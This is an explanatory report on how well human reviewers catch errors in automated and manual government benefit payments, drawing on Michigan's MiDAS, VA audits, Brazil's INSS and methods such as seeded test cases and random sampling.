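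By May 2017 Michigan had re-examined 14,454 fraud cases with some staff involvement and reversed 47.5% of them. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Reviewers needed weekly wages from the employer to spot that mistake, because the averaged figure didn't reveal it. In another 15%, staff reached the claimant and learned something new, which an investigator might have done before the accusation.

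The 72% may include some real fraud. After the US Department of Labor disallowed averaging, the state reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't. In those cases, a reversal means the state could not prove its accusation.

There is also some doubt about what "staff involvement" meant. In MiDAS, "batch" beside a stage of a case meant that the software had moved the case on, and the only proof of human involvement was an employee's edit to the file. One claimant, Kristen Mendyk, received demands for more than $32,000. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against her, but the record showed "batch" beside the decisive steps, which took place seconds apart, between 8 pm and 1 am. Software had apparently decided her cases after an employee opened them.

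The state's consultant, CSG, had instead recommended that the system propose a decision and an examiner review it. The examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the system, but not to agree with it. This review might not have cleared many more people. Michigan has since outlawed fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identified.

### How often staff make mistakes

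An automated payment system should be compared with the staff it replaces, who also make many mistakes. The 2019 audit of SSA's manual back payments found errors in 18% of a random sample.

VA provides a larger and more recent baseline. The VA inspector general's *Review of VBA's Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) examined a random sample of 229 cases from 2024 in which staff proposed to reduce or stop a veteran's disability compensation. It estimated that staff made at least one error in about 9,300 of 27,100 such cases, or 34%.

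Only about 4,000 of those cases, or 15% of the total, led to a wrong payment. The rest had faults such as an incomplete record of past disability ratings, which might cause a wrong payment later. An agency that wants to know whether software pays more accurately than staff should compare the software's rate of wrong payments with the 15%. Reducing a benefit is a long procedure with legal notices and waiting periods, so staff probably make fewer mistakes when they approve a simple claim.

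The wrong payments came to at least $16.9 million, or about $4,200 each, and included both underpayments and overpayments. In one case, staff proposed to cut a veteran's rating for a heart condition from 100% to 10%, but the letter proposing the cut gave the wrong reason. VA should have sent a new letter and waited again before cutting the rating. Because it did not, it underpaid the veteran by about $26,600. In another case, staff proposed to reduce a rating for lung cancer, but a different employee closed the task before anyone made the final decision. VA overpaid that veteran by about $43,000 over 16 months.

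Managers had no chance to catch many of these errors. When VA wants to cut a benefit because an earlier decision was clearly mistaken, a manager or designated reviewer signs the proposal. After the veteran has had time to respond, staff write the final decision, which needs another signature only if new evidence has arrived. About 5,900 of the 9,300 cases with errors involved final decisions of this kind. The usual errors were a wrong effective date or an incomplete record, which staff introduced after the manager had signed the proposal.

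VA did not always follow even the limited rule for a second signature. In about 4,400 of the 5,900 cases, new evidence had arrived but no one had signed the final decision. VA OIG recommended closer review of all such decisions, with or without new evidence, and VA agreed. A sign-off tied to a payment's fingerprint guards against this fault.

### Automatic and manual refusals in Brazil

Brazil's social security institute, INSS, is a rare case where software and staff can be compared within the same agency. It decides many applications for pensions and other benefits automatically. A machine-learning tool groups similar applications and identifies those suitable for an automatic decision, and predefined rules determine the outcome.

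Brazil's federal audit court (TCU) found that 13.2% of refusals by staff in 2023 were wrong, as were 10.94% of automated refusals between January and May 2024, according to the Brazilian news agency Folhapress. Imenes (2025) adds the two rates and reports that 24.14% of applications were wrongly refused, but the rates are shares of different groups, so adding them is meaningless. The overall share of refusals that were wrong must lie between the two rates.

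INSS sends staff the applications with complicated documents and lets software handle the simpler ones, so the software's lower error rate does not show that it is more accurate than staff. Suppose that 70% of the refusals by staff concern hard cases, and that staff get 16% of those wrong but only 7% of the easy ones. Their overall error rate would be 13.3%, higher than the software's, even though they would be more accurate than the software on easy cases like the ones it handles. TCU also drew its two samples from different periods and left out some benefits, including disability benefits.

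The software's error rate may also be an underestimate. The auditors found that 10.94% of automatic refusals were definitely wrong and that another 28.64% had inconsistencies that could have led to a wrong result. If even a tenth of that second group were wrong, the software's error rate would have been higher than the staff's.

INSS also ties higher pay to productivity targets, and employees told the auditors that managers valued output much more than quality. About 40% said they usually worked beyond their hours to meet the targets. Some relied on a WhatsApp group for answers to technical questions because it was quicker than official channels. TCU told INSS to reconsider its targets now that software handles the easy cases and leaves staff with a higher share of difficult ones. An agency that reviews held payments will face the same problem, since a good risk criterion fills the queue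 with difficult cases.

INSS's own auditors later examined why the software refuses applications. In the first half of 2025, it decided 543,419 applications for six benefits and refused 280,231 of them, slightly more than half. The auditors reviewed 261 refusals and found that in 110 (42%), an answer on the claimant's form conflicted with an attached document or with government records (INSS, *Automação da análise dos requerimentos de benefícios*, 2026). They blamed much of this on unclear questions on the form. A caseworker who opened the attachment could have noticed the conflict and asked the claimant about it.

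A less visible fault of automatic grants is that the software ignores records with unresolved problems, so it can award a lower pension than the claimant deserves. According to Grupo JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026), TCU ruled on this in June 2026 and gave INSS 180 days to change its systems. Claimants must receive the undisputed amount and a notice of any problem that, if resolved, could raise it.

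Nobody can yet say whether INSS's software has become more or less accurate since TCU's samples. CGU, Brazil's comptroller general, had recommended that INSS formalise and monitor the scenarios in which software decides a case. In January 2026, INSS's auditors found that it still had not properly documented these scenarios and lacked adequate checks on the quality of automatic decisions, although it had a target of settling 55% of applications automatically by the end of 2025.

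## Why reviewers approve wrong payments

One VA authoriser in Philadelphia signed off about 85,300 disability claims in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, roughly 19 times the national average for the job. Authorisers check awards that colleagues have decided and prepared, then release them. According to VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025), this authoriser spent an average of 4.7 minutes on each claim, while authorisers elsewhere spent about 21. VA staff had decided the claims, so trust in a machine does not explain the inaccurate authorisations.

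### What the authoriser did not open

Before releasing an award, an authoriser has to confirm that the right person signed the application and that colleagues decided every condition the veteran claimed. This normally means opening the application, the veteran's discharge papers and any form appointing a representative. According to VA's records, the authoriser released about 15,600 decisions between January and June 2024, and opened no documents for about 300 of them. Of the roughly 17,700 documents the authoriser did open, 28 were applications, six were discharge papers and four were forms appointing a representative. About 91% were the narratives in which rating staff explain their decisions. An authoriser may spot a contradiction in a narrative, but the narrative won't mention a condition that the rating staff forgot.

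Auditors rechecked a random sample of 32 of these decisions and found at least one error in 27 (84%). Most of the errors did not change a payment.

| Kind of error | Decisions in the sample | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payment | 4 of 32 | An attorney with no authority to act for a veteran signed the application, and VA overpaid the veteran by about $14,300 |
| Possible effect on benefits | Some | Rating staff never decided a veteran's claim for sleep apnoea |
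| Procedural fault | More than half | VA's system carried the wrong label for a claim, which could distort published processing times |

Four of 32 is 12.5%, but with such a small sample the true share of wrong payments could be anywhere from about 4% to 29%. The amount of money is even less certain. VA OIG reports at least $2.2 million in wrong payments, the bottom of its range, and its central estimate is $11.8 million. The central estimate implies that the four errors in the sample totaled about $24,000, with more than half of that from the attorney's case. If that one payment had been right, the central estimate would have been under $5 million.

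The audit gives no error rate for other authorisers, so it does not show how many of these errors a normal review would have caught. A rough comparison is the 34% error rate that VA OIG (2026) estimated for cases in which staff proposed to reduce a veteran's benefit. The authoriser's 84% is much higher, but the benefit-reduction cases followed a different procedure, so careless authorising may not explain the whole gap.

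VA also objected that authorisers are not trained to evaluate disabilities or to decide whether military service caused them. Even a careful authoriser would therefore have missed some errors. But authorisers don't need medical training to compare the conditions listed on an application with those listed in the decision.

### Output that the office needed

VA judges the directors of its regional offices partly on how many claims their offices complete, and sometimes ties bonuses to the result. In fiscal year 2023, the authoriser contributed 30,694 claims towards Philadelphia's goal of 54,420, and the office finished about 1,700 above the goal. In 2024, the office needed about 66,900 claims for the top rating and completed 67,151, a third of them through the authoriser. In each of the three years, the office would have missed even its basic goal without the authoriser, unless colleagues had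 picked up the work.

Managers knew how much they depended on the authoriser. One assistant manager wrote that it would take four people to do the authoriser's work. When the district office asked about the numbers in October 2023, the same manager told the authoriser's supervisor that the two of them had been waiting five years for that question.

The district director asked the head of the Philadelphia office about six claims released within 78 minutes, saying that no one could physically release so many and do the job properly. She answered that the authoriser mostly handled simple claims, which the supervisor had already screened, and studied two at a time for half an hour before releasing both. The evidence gave these explanations little support. Only about 55% of the authoriser's claims in early 2024 involved three or fewer conditions, and the supervisor told auditors that not every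 claim had been screened. Auditors also found that the authoriser had completed actions on 27 claims in those 78 minutes.

Other authorisers in the team also received screened claims, but some checked them again. The supervisor explained that employees could not use the screening as an excuse if a quality check found an error. This is one person's account, but it suggests that people check a colleague's work more carefully when they think they will be held responsible for the result, which the fast authoriser had little reason to expect.

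In about October 2023, a manager limited the authoriser to eight to ten claims an hour, half the previous pace. The authoriser did not always keep to the limit, because releasing 15,600 decisions in six months at ten an hour would have taken about 60 hours a week. All 32 decisions in the auditors' sample date from after the limit began. The authoriser opened only the narrative in 31 of them and opened nothing in the other. The manager had allowed more time for each claim without finding out how the authoriser used it.

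VA's headquarters analysed the authoriser's output in August 2024, as did a team of managers from other offices that December. The team's leader said part of its task was to look for good practices that other offices could copy. The team found none and described the volume as a potential risk. Both groups counted transactions without checking which documents the authoriser had opened. An unusually fast pace is only a reason for suspicion, since some claims are simple, but opening just 28 applications for 15,600 decisions is hard to explain innocently.

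### Quality checks that found almost nothing

VA did check the authoriser's work. Quality specialists generally review three randomly chosen cases a month for each authoriser, and they rated this authoriser at about 96.9% in fiscal years 2023 and 2024. VA OIG and VA's own team of managers blamed the small number of checks, which covered less than 1% of the authoriser's work.

Sample size cannot be the whole explanation. The precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on the number of cases in it, not on their share of the total. VA OIG found the problem with 32 cases, while the specialists should have seen about 72 over the two years. At an error rate of 84%, three cases in a month would all be clean only about 0.4% of the time. At that rate, about 60 of the 72 cases should have failed, but if VA calculates the rating by case, 96.9% means that about two did.

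VA may calculate the rating differently, perhaps as the share of tasks done correctly. Six tasks on the specialists' checklist generally apply to authorisers. But if each faulty decision failed one of those six, the authoriser would still have scored only about 86%. If specialists had counted only wrong payments, the score would have been about 87%.

The checklist covers whether VA decided every condition the veteran claimed and whether its systems carry the right labels. It also has a category for faults that need correcting but are not "critical", and a wrong label can be recorded as either critical or non-critical. Some of the procedural faults may have been recorded as non-critical and never counted against the authoriser.

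The specialists may also have missed errors. VA OIG's *Deficiencies in the Quality Review Team Program* (2020) estimated that 9,900 of 28,400 quality reviews completed between July and September 2018, or 35%, missed at least one error. Those reviews covered the staff who decide claims, not authorisers. The published summary does not give the number of reviewed cases that contained errors, which is needed to calculate a catch rate. According to the summary, a specialist reviews only the employee's own action, not the whole file. This limit could matter in Philadelphia, because a specialist who looks at the award and the letter but not the application could miss the same omission as the authoriser.

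A senior VA official suggested more checks for employees with very high output. More checks would make the rating more precise, but it would still be wrong if the specialists use the same checklist and overlook the same errors. VA needed someone to recheck a few of the cases that had passed.

### When a machine gives the advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It is a likely explanation when a reviewer approves a wrong automated payment, but researchers don't always find it in experiments.

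In one experiment, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The researchers found no sign that people followed the algorithm more readily, and a second experiment gave the same result. Participants may still have followed both sources too often, because the experiments only compared one with the other. Replacing the software's proposal with a colleague's might therefore not make an agency's reviewers any more sceptical. The Philadelphia authoriser approved decisions with little scrutiny even though no algorithm had proposed them.

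The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow advice that predicted poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. The first experiment did not test this, so the finding comes from a single experiment and needs more support. Judging a teacher is also quite different from checking a payment.

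If reviewers behave like this, they would add to the unfairness of a biased risk score. In the earlier example with two groups, the score held 4,900 correct payments in each, although far fewer claimants were born abroad. Suppose reviewers wrongly stop 5% of these held payments for people born in the country, but 8% for people born abroad because they find the warning easier to believe. They would stop 245 in the first group and 392 in the second. A person born abroad with a correct claim would then be 6.4 times as likely to lose money as one born in the country, compared with four times as likely when reviewers treat everyone alike. An agency can check for this bias by comparing how often reviewers accept the same warning for different groups.

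### When almost every payment is right

Reviewers may also approve wrong payments because they have learned from experience that most warning signs are harmless. A caseworker who reviews 370 payments a month sees about seven wrong ones if 2% of those in the queue are wrong, and about 40 if selecting payments by risk score has raised the share to 10.9%.

Suppose a discrepancy such as an unexplained deposit appears in 60% of wrong payments and 5% of right ones. About 20% of the payments with this discrepancy are wrong in the first queue, compared with about 59% in the second. A caseworker who investigates these payments in the first queue will find that about four in five are right. The caseworker might understandably stop investigating them, although each is still about ten times as likely to be wrong as a typical payment in that queue.

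Caseworkers also hear about payments they wrongly stopped much more often than about overpayments they missed. Claimants who lose money may appeal, but those who receive too much have little reason to complain, and an auditor may not find the mistake for years.

This calculation assumes reasonable behaviour and doesn't measure how real caseworkers behave. If it is roughly right, an agency should not assume that its reviewers will have the same catch rate in every queue. The earlier threshold examples make that assumption, so they probably overstate how well a value threshold works, because it fills the queue with large payments that are mostly right. SSA's reviewers also check mostly correct awards and expect to overturn only 1.6% of them, so a catch rate measured on a queue with many errors could overstate theirs.

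### Whether more time would help

Time pressure must have played a part in Philadelphia, as the gap between 4.7 and 21 minutes suggests. No one can read an application, discharge papers and an award carefully in three minutes. At the national average of 20.9 minutes, the claims the authoriser released in 2023 would have taken nearly 14,000 hours, or more than six years of full-time work.

But when managers roughly halved the authoriser's hourly pace, the authoriser still left the applications unopened. VA's quality specialists had far more time per case than the authoriser. Their 2019 performance standard was an average of ten reviews a day, weighted by difficulty, or about 48 minutes each in an eight-hour day. Their 2018 reviews missed errors in more than a third of cases. If they had about as much time then, even experts miss a lot with about 48 minutes per case.

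These comparisons are rough because the specialists looked for more kinds of error in harder cases. They suggest that reviewers need enough time to do a good review, but that having it does not guarantee one. An agency that finds reviewers rushing should give them more time, then check whether they use it to look at the evidence.

### Disagreement creates more work

VA's quality checks also show how a process can make approving easier than objecting. The review ends if a specialist finds no error, but if the specialist records one, a second specialist checks whether it is justified. The employee whose work was reviewed can then contest the finding, and a manager decides who is right.

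The extra step protects employees from unfair criticism, but no second specialist checks the reviews in which the first found no errors, so nobody is likely to notice an error the first one missed. A specialist with a daily target therefore saves time by finding no errors and runs little risk.

Managers often undid the specialists' work as well. In the same three months of 2018, employees contested the findings in about 870 reviews, and VA OIG estimated that managers wrongly overturned error findings in 430 of them. When employees accepted the findings, they still left 18% of the errors uncorrected. A specialist who has seen this might reasonably doubt that recording the next error is worth the trouble. The audit did not measure how much this discouraged specialists, and it identified inadequate oversight and poor objectivity as the main weaknesses.

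An agency could correct the imbalance by also sending some reviews that found no error for a second check. Reviewers would then risk being corrected for missing an error as well as for reporting one that wasn't there.

Making it effortless to overrule an automated proposal would cause different mistakes. A dozen improper overrides of VA's claims software led to more than $67,000 in wrongful disability payments and medical costs, according to FedScoop's *VA OIG*. Staff had not properly justified the changes, and VA had not monitored the software enough. A reviewer who overrules a correct proposal needs to explain why, just like one who approves a wrong proposal.

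### Staff who followed the wrong instructions

In December 2021, VA began using software to help with claims from veterans who said their high blood pressure had got worse. The software searched VA treatment records for blood pressure readings and medication, and put them on a summary sheet. A member of the rating staff then decided the claim, and the software did not release any money.

VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) examined 60 of these claims and found that 16 decisions (27%) were wrong. Some summary sheets left out readings or medication, and others didn't show that a reading came from an emergency room, where a patient's blood pressure may be unusually high. These findings alone don't establish that staff made the wrong decisions because they trusted poor summaries.

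Auditors instead traced the wrong decisions mainly to guidance from VA's automation office. It differed from VA's manual on how to identify a veteran's typical blood pressure and on when the evidence was good enough to decide a claim without a medical examination. Staff who followed the guidance carefully could therefore reach the wrong result, much as Michigan's investigators did when they applied the same faulty logic as the state's fraud software.

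The two samples support the auditors' explanation. Auditors found faults in 37% of the first 30 summary sheets and 57% of the next 30, but they found eight wrong decisions in each sample. If the sheets had been the main cause, the number of wrong decisions would probably have risen as the sheets got worse. With only 30 claims in each sample, though, chance could have hidden a modest rise.

Each sheet carried a note that the software did not check every source and that staff still had to review all the evidence. The note was accurate, but following it meant doing nearly all the work the software was supposed to save, so a reviewer who wanted to save time would have had to ignore it.

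VA's checkers reported that the sheets were 100% accurate, including ones in which auditors had found faults. An official later told auditors that these local quality staff may have been the wrong people to do the checks because they had no expertise in automation. VA then hired a contractor, who had found faults on every sheet examined as of January 2023.

VA had hardly tested the decisions themselves. Its ordinary quality programme had reviewed only three of the 183 claims, and found no errors. The small sample is a good explanation for that result, because if 27% of decisions are wrong, three random cases will all be correct about 39% of the time. Meanwhile, by January 2023, VA had extended the automation to 56 more types of disability and eight regional offices.

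VA OIG found that quality review was also less rigorous for automated decisions on survivors' death benefits than for traditional claims. In such a system, a reviewer who approves a wrong payment because a summary looks complete would be even less likely to learn of the mistake.

### Whether oversight rules make faulty systems acceptable

An early version of Ben Green's paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that they generally can't. He also argues that the policies can legitimise faulty systems. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the person who makes the final decision,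 and so avoid the question of whether it should use the software at all.

The UK's child benefit suspensions fit the second part of his argument well. HMRC's process would have satisfied a rule that only requires a human decision, because staff made every decision to suspend. Yet they usually looked for evidence of where a family lived only after the money had stopped.

Philadelphia appears to fit the first part. VA regards authorisers as the last line of defence against errors, but the one there rarely opened the documents needed to find them. Green has also described workload as a problem, telling the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (quoted by Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

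The Philadelphia case is weaker evidence that people are unable to do the work, because the authoriser could have opened the applications and did not. Most authorisers spent more than four times as long on a claim as this one did, and some in Philadelphia rechecked work that a supervisor had already screened. If they caught many more errors, that would be a reason to manage reviewers better rather than do without them. But VA OIG did not measure how many errors the others caught, so the case doesn't show whether better management would be enough. The random test at the Board of Veterans' Appeals is better evidence for Green's argument, because those reviewers were skilled lawyers working full time, and their reviews still made no visible difference to appeals.

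In some cases, people did correct a machine. HMRC staff who searched payroll records cleared some families in the pilot before their payments were suspended, and restored thousands of payments during the main rollout. They succeeded because they had a specific question, a record in which they could find the answer, and the authority to act on it. Even so, many of the families whose payments they suspended in the pilot were eligible.

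Another reply to Green is that a weak reviewer may still be better than none. Michigan's fraud findings held up more often when an investigator had also handled them, although the state may have sent investigators the stronger cases. But if an agency adopts a worse system because it expects reviewers to catch the errors, claimants can end up worse off than they would with a better system and no reviewer.

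Much of the disagreement is about who should have to prove that oversight works. If an agency can assume it works until someone shows otherwise, Philadelphia's authoriser could have continued indefinitely, with a quality rating of 96.9%. It would be safer to assume that reviewers catch nothing until the agency has measured what they catch. The agency could still use reviewers until then, since people can explain decisions and respond to a claimant in ways that software may not. But it shouldn't let a faulty rule or model pay benefits just because someone will sign each payment.

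### What has been tried

VA has tried several remedies, mostly without testing them properly. In January 2018 it began sending quality reviews to specialists in other offices, so that nobody would have to judge a colleague from their own office. The estimate that 35% of reviews missed errors comes from six months later. Without a figure from before the change, we cannot tell whether the reviews improved, but using reviewers from other offices clearly did not solve the problem.

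Replacing the checkers had a larger effect on the blood pressure project, where the first checkers reported that VA was 100% accurate and the contractor found faults on every sheet. This was not a fair comparison, because the contractor may have examined different sheets or applied a stricter standard. But auditors had also found faults in sheets that the first checkers had passed, so the contractor was probably more accurate. People who check software need to know how it fails, and here they needed to look for missing records as well as misread ones.

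A more direct remedy would use the same data that exposed the Philadelphia authoriser. VA already records which documents an authoriser opens, so its system could block sign-off until the authoriser has opened the application. This would have stopped all 32 releases in the sample. An authoriser could still open the application without reading it, so the system might also require them to enter something that appears only there, such as the number of conditions claimed, and hold the payment if the answer differs from the number in the decision. VA does not appear to have tested either step, and an agency that tries them should put seeded cases in the queue to see whether reviewers find more errors.

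An agency could also limit how much of one person's output counts towards an office's target. If Philadelphia had received no credit for an authoriser's claims beyond, say, three times the national average, its managers would have had much less reason to defend the pace. The limit would need to apply to the managers' targets as well as the employee's, because the managers explained the numbers away.

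VA agreed in 2025 to correct the errors that auditors had found and to review its controls on employees with unusually high output. Its deadlines were the end of December for the corrections and the end of January 2026 for the review. A VA spokesperson told Task & Purpose that work on both was under way, but VA OIG's summary page for the audit lists both recommendations as open.

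## Testing the reviewers and the payments nobody held

An agency's ordinary records don't show which wrong payments reviewers approved or which ones the software released without review. To find out whether a threshold works, the agency has to test reviewers on known errors and recheck a random sample of payments.

### Planting errors in the queue

A seeded case is a test payment with a known error that the agency places in the queue to see whether the reviewer finds it. Many countries require airports to test baggage screeners this way. A system called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the screener spots it, the system reveals that it was a test, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

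To test the reviewers, someone outside their team could copy an old, correct claim, change the claimant's identity and move the effective date back by a year. The claim should arrive through the usual channel, because staff who recognise a test may take more care. *Blind testing in firearms* explains that forensic analysts' accuracy may look too high when they know about the test. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, describe how a Houston laboratory studied how each section received its evidence before creating disguised cases. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that odd-looking test images could make the airport system less effective. A benefit claim might look equally odd if the claimant had no earlier letters or calls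 on file.

The payment system has to discard a seeded payment even if a reviewer signs it, and the reviewer's screen must not show that the payment is a test. Someone also has to answer the phone if the reviewer calls the claimant. The agency should also plant some correct payments with plausible warnings, since a reviewer could catch every seeded error by refusing everything.

Suppose each of the 30 caseworkers in the earlier example receives four seeded cases a month among about 370 payments. The team spends 42 hours a month on these 120 cases, about a third of one caseworker's time. If the team catches 72 of them, its catch rate is 60%, give or take nine percentage points. One caseworker sees only 48 seeded cases in a year, so the margin for an individual is about 14 points even after a year. The agency can therefore judge the team every month, but should be cautious about ranking individuals.

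Adding many more seeded cases would shorten the wait but distort the result, because people find errors more easily when errors are common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the share of targets people missed rose fourfold when the proportion of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. If one payment in three were a test, reviewers would probably do better than in an ordinary week.

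It is less clear that seeding makes reviewers better. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked used bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but it also increased false alarms, which in a benefits queue would be wrongful stops. The experiments tested people searching images, so they are only a rough guide to caseworkers reading files.

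The seeded errors should include underpayments, because reviewers may be better at noticing mistakes in one direction. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child welfare service whose software accidentally showed call workers wrong risk scores. Among cases with similar displayed scores, staff took up far more of those whose displayed score was too low. The evidence that they corrected scores that were too high was much weaker, and came mainly from the highest-risk group. Staff had therefore noticed something the score missed, but a test with only one kind of error would have given a misleading catch rate.

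Asking reviewers how well they are doing is a poor substitute for testing them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose the particular defect.

A simpler check can show signs of weak review before any seeding begins. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software testing, recommends comparing how often reviewers overrule a machine with how often the machine is wrong. If 40 of a caseworker's 370 payments are likely to be wrong and the caseworker changes four, the caseworker is catching about 10% of the errors at most.

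Good results on cases with planted errors don't guarantee good results on real ones, because people can only plant the kinds of error they have thought of. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares such tests to calibrating an instrument, where passing doesn't guarantee accurate measurements in the field but failing rules out any claim of accuracy.

### Two reviewers who do not confer

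Independent double review uses real payments, so nobody has to invent errors. Two reviewers check the same payments without seeing each other's answers, and the agency compares their findings.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 errors and the second finds 24, with 18 in common. The first has found 18 of the second's 24, which suggests a catch rate of 75%. The second has found 18 of the first's 30, or 60%. If the first reviewer's 30 errors are 75% of the total, there are 40 errors in all. With a and b as the numbers that each reviewer finds and m as the number in common, the estimate is:

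Total errors = a × b ÷ m

Between them the reviewers have found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), so about four remain that neither has noticed.

This method works only if one reviewer finding an error doesn't change the chance that the other finds it. Colleagues with the same training and the same screen tend to miss the same things. If the payments also contain 20 errors that neither reviewer can see, such as wages from an employer missing from the file, the reviewers' findings stay the same, and so does the estimate.

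| | Estimate from the two reviews | True figure with 20 errors hidden from both |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in all | 40 | 60 |
| First reviewer's catch rate | 75% | 50% |
| Second reviewer's catch rate | 60% | 40% |
| Errors that both missed | 4 | 24 |

When two reviewers share the same habits, both look better than they are, and a third reviewer with those habits would not reveal this. The agency needs someone who gathers different evidence, for example by ringing the employer or obtaining a record that the caseworkers cannot open. Reviewers who specialise create the opposite bias. If one mostly checks dates and the other mostly checks income, they will have few findings in common, and the formula will overestimate the number of errors and underestimate the catch rate.

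A third person also has to check that the reported errors are real. If the six payments that only the second reviewer reported as errors were correct, the estimated total would fall from 40 to 30, and the first reviewer's catch rate would rise from 75% to 100%.

### Sampling straight-through payments

Double review covers only payments that reach a reviewer, so the agency also needs to check a random sample of straight-through payments, either before or after release.

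Random holds can stop incorrect payments before they go out, but they keep people waiting. Checking payments after release avoids this delay, and a reviewer who looks three months later may have wage reports that did not exist on the payment date. But the agency then has to recover any overpayments. An agency could use random holds for large one-off payments and check most monthly benefits after release. In either case, software should choose the sample randomly from all payments that passed the criteria, so that managers cannot leave out awkward cases.

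If a thorough check of 300 random payments finds no errors, the agency can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If the error rate were 1%, the chance that all 300 would be right is 0.99 to the power of 300, or just under 5%. Dividing three by the number of payments checked gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes a check of about 3,000 payments with no errors.

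| Errors in a sample of 300 | Best estimate of the error rate | The rate is probably below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% |

A sample of 300 checks is enough whether there are 50,000 payments or five million. At 21 minutes each, the checks take 105 hours, less than a month's work for one caseworker. But the table's figures hold only if the checker finds every error. If the checker catches only 60% of errors and finds none in the sample, the true error rate is below about 1.7%.

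Counting payments can also hide where the money goes. Suppose an agency makes 99,000 payments of 200 and 1,000 payments of 20,000. The large ones account for about half the money, but a simple random sample of 300 would include only about three of them. To measure money lost, the agency should give each payment a chance of selection proportional to its amount, which would put about 150 large payments in the sample. The agency can then estimate the share of all the money that was overpaid by averaging the overpaid share of each sampled payment.

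The agency still needs the simple random sample to protect claimants, because sampling by amount is unlikely to pick a payment that is far too small and cannot pick one that is wrongly zero.

### What auditors found in VA's survivor claims

VA software can grant and pay survivor benefits with no person involved. The VA Office of Inspector General checked a sample of 160 grants from the roughly 8,100 it estimated the software had made between September 2023 and August 2024.

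| Fault | Decisions in the sample of 160 |
|---|---|
| The decision did not list the evidence properly | 160 |
| The decision lacked the long explanation then required | 159 |
| The letter left out findings in the claimant's favour | 145 |
| An internal summary listed conditions in the wrong order | 134 |
| VA paid the wrong amount or the wrong person | 9 |

From these results, the auditors estimated that at least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural deficiency. The radio station WHQR's headline, *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims*, greatly overstated the problem. The evidence supported most of the grants, and most families received what they were owed, but with a poor explanation of why. The explanation still matters because a widow can't rely on a binding finding in her favour if nobody has told her about it.

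The auditors reported that at least 2% of decisions led to improper payments, totalling at least $2.7 million. WHQR described that money as overpayments, but the figure also includes underpayments. Nieberg (2026) gives a more careful account in *A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims* and notes that investigators found no wrongful refusals, though they could hardly have found any in a sample that contained only grants.

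The auditors wrote "at least" because their estimate rests on nine cases, so they cautiously reported its lower limit. Their central estimate was 418 decisions, or about 5%, and $6.7 million. The range for decisions ran from 124 to 713, or up to about 9%. The lower limit is a fair figure for accusing an agency of wasting money, since the true figure is probably higher, but an agency deciding whether software can safely make payments on its own should look at the upper limit.

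On the central estimate, wrong payments averaged about $825 per automated grant. With the costs, catch rate and recovery rate from the earlier threshold example, reviewing every grant would save about $350 per grant, cost about $55, and take only two caseworkers. Using the $2.7 million figure, it would still save about $140 per grant. These estimates leave out wrongful stops, which could be costly for a benefit that may continue for many years. Reviewing every grant is also worthwhile only until VA finds and repairs the faulty rules.

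In one case, the software matched a veteran's service-connected hypertension with the pulmonary hypertension on the death certificate, a different condition. It approved payments of $22,692 two days after the family applied, according to Nieberg. VA should have asked for a medical opinion on whether the two were linked. A fixed trigger could hold any claim in which the cause of death is not exactly the condition VA had already accepted.

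The audit didn't compare the software's decisions with survivor claims that staff decided by hand, so it can't show whether the software was less accurate than staff. VA staff told the auditors that their colleagues often used short explanations too. GovCIO's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports that pending claims fell from 29,299 in January 2025 to 9,349 in March 2026, a drop VA attributed partly to automated tools. Much faster decisions are a large benefit to grieving families, and a reason to repair the software instead of abandoning it.

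### Why VA's own checks missed the faults

VA used one quality checklist for claims that staff decided and another for automated claims. Reviewers used the second to check whether the software read the data correctly, followed its rules and was right to grant the claim. That checklist did not cover the list of evidence, the explanation or the favourable findings, so software that perfectly followed an incomplete rule would pass.

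VA defended having two checklists by arguing that manual claims vary with the person handling them, while automated ones do not. This is partly right. Software won't omit a date through fatigue, so checking the same date on thousands of letters would be a waste. But someone still has to compare each rule with the law at least once, and the automated checklist did not include that step.

An analyst had noticed one of the faults in April 2020 and reported that automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. The office in charge closed the report that month without acting, because it thought the decision and the letter together met the law. More than three years later, the evidence list was inadequate in all 160 sampled decisions. A faulty rule gives the same result whenever the same facts arise, while a clerk who makes this mistake may learn better or move to another job.

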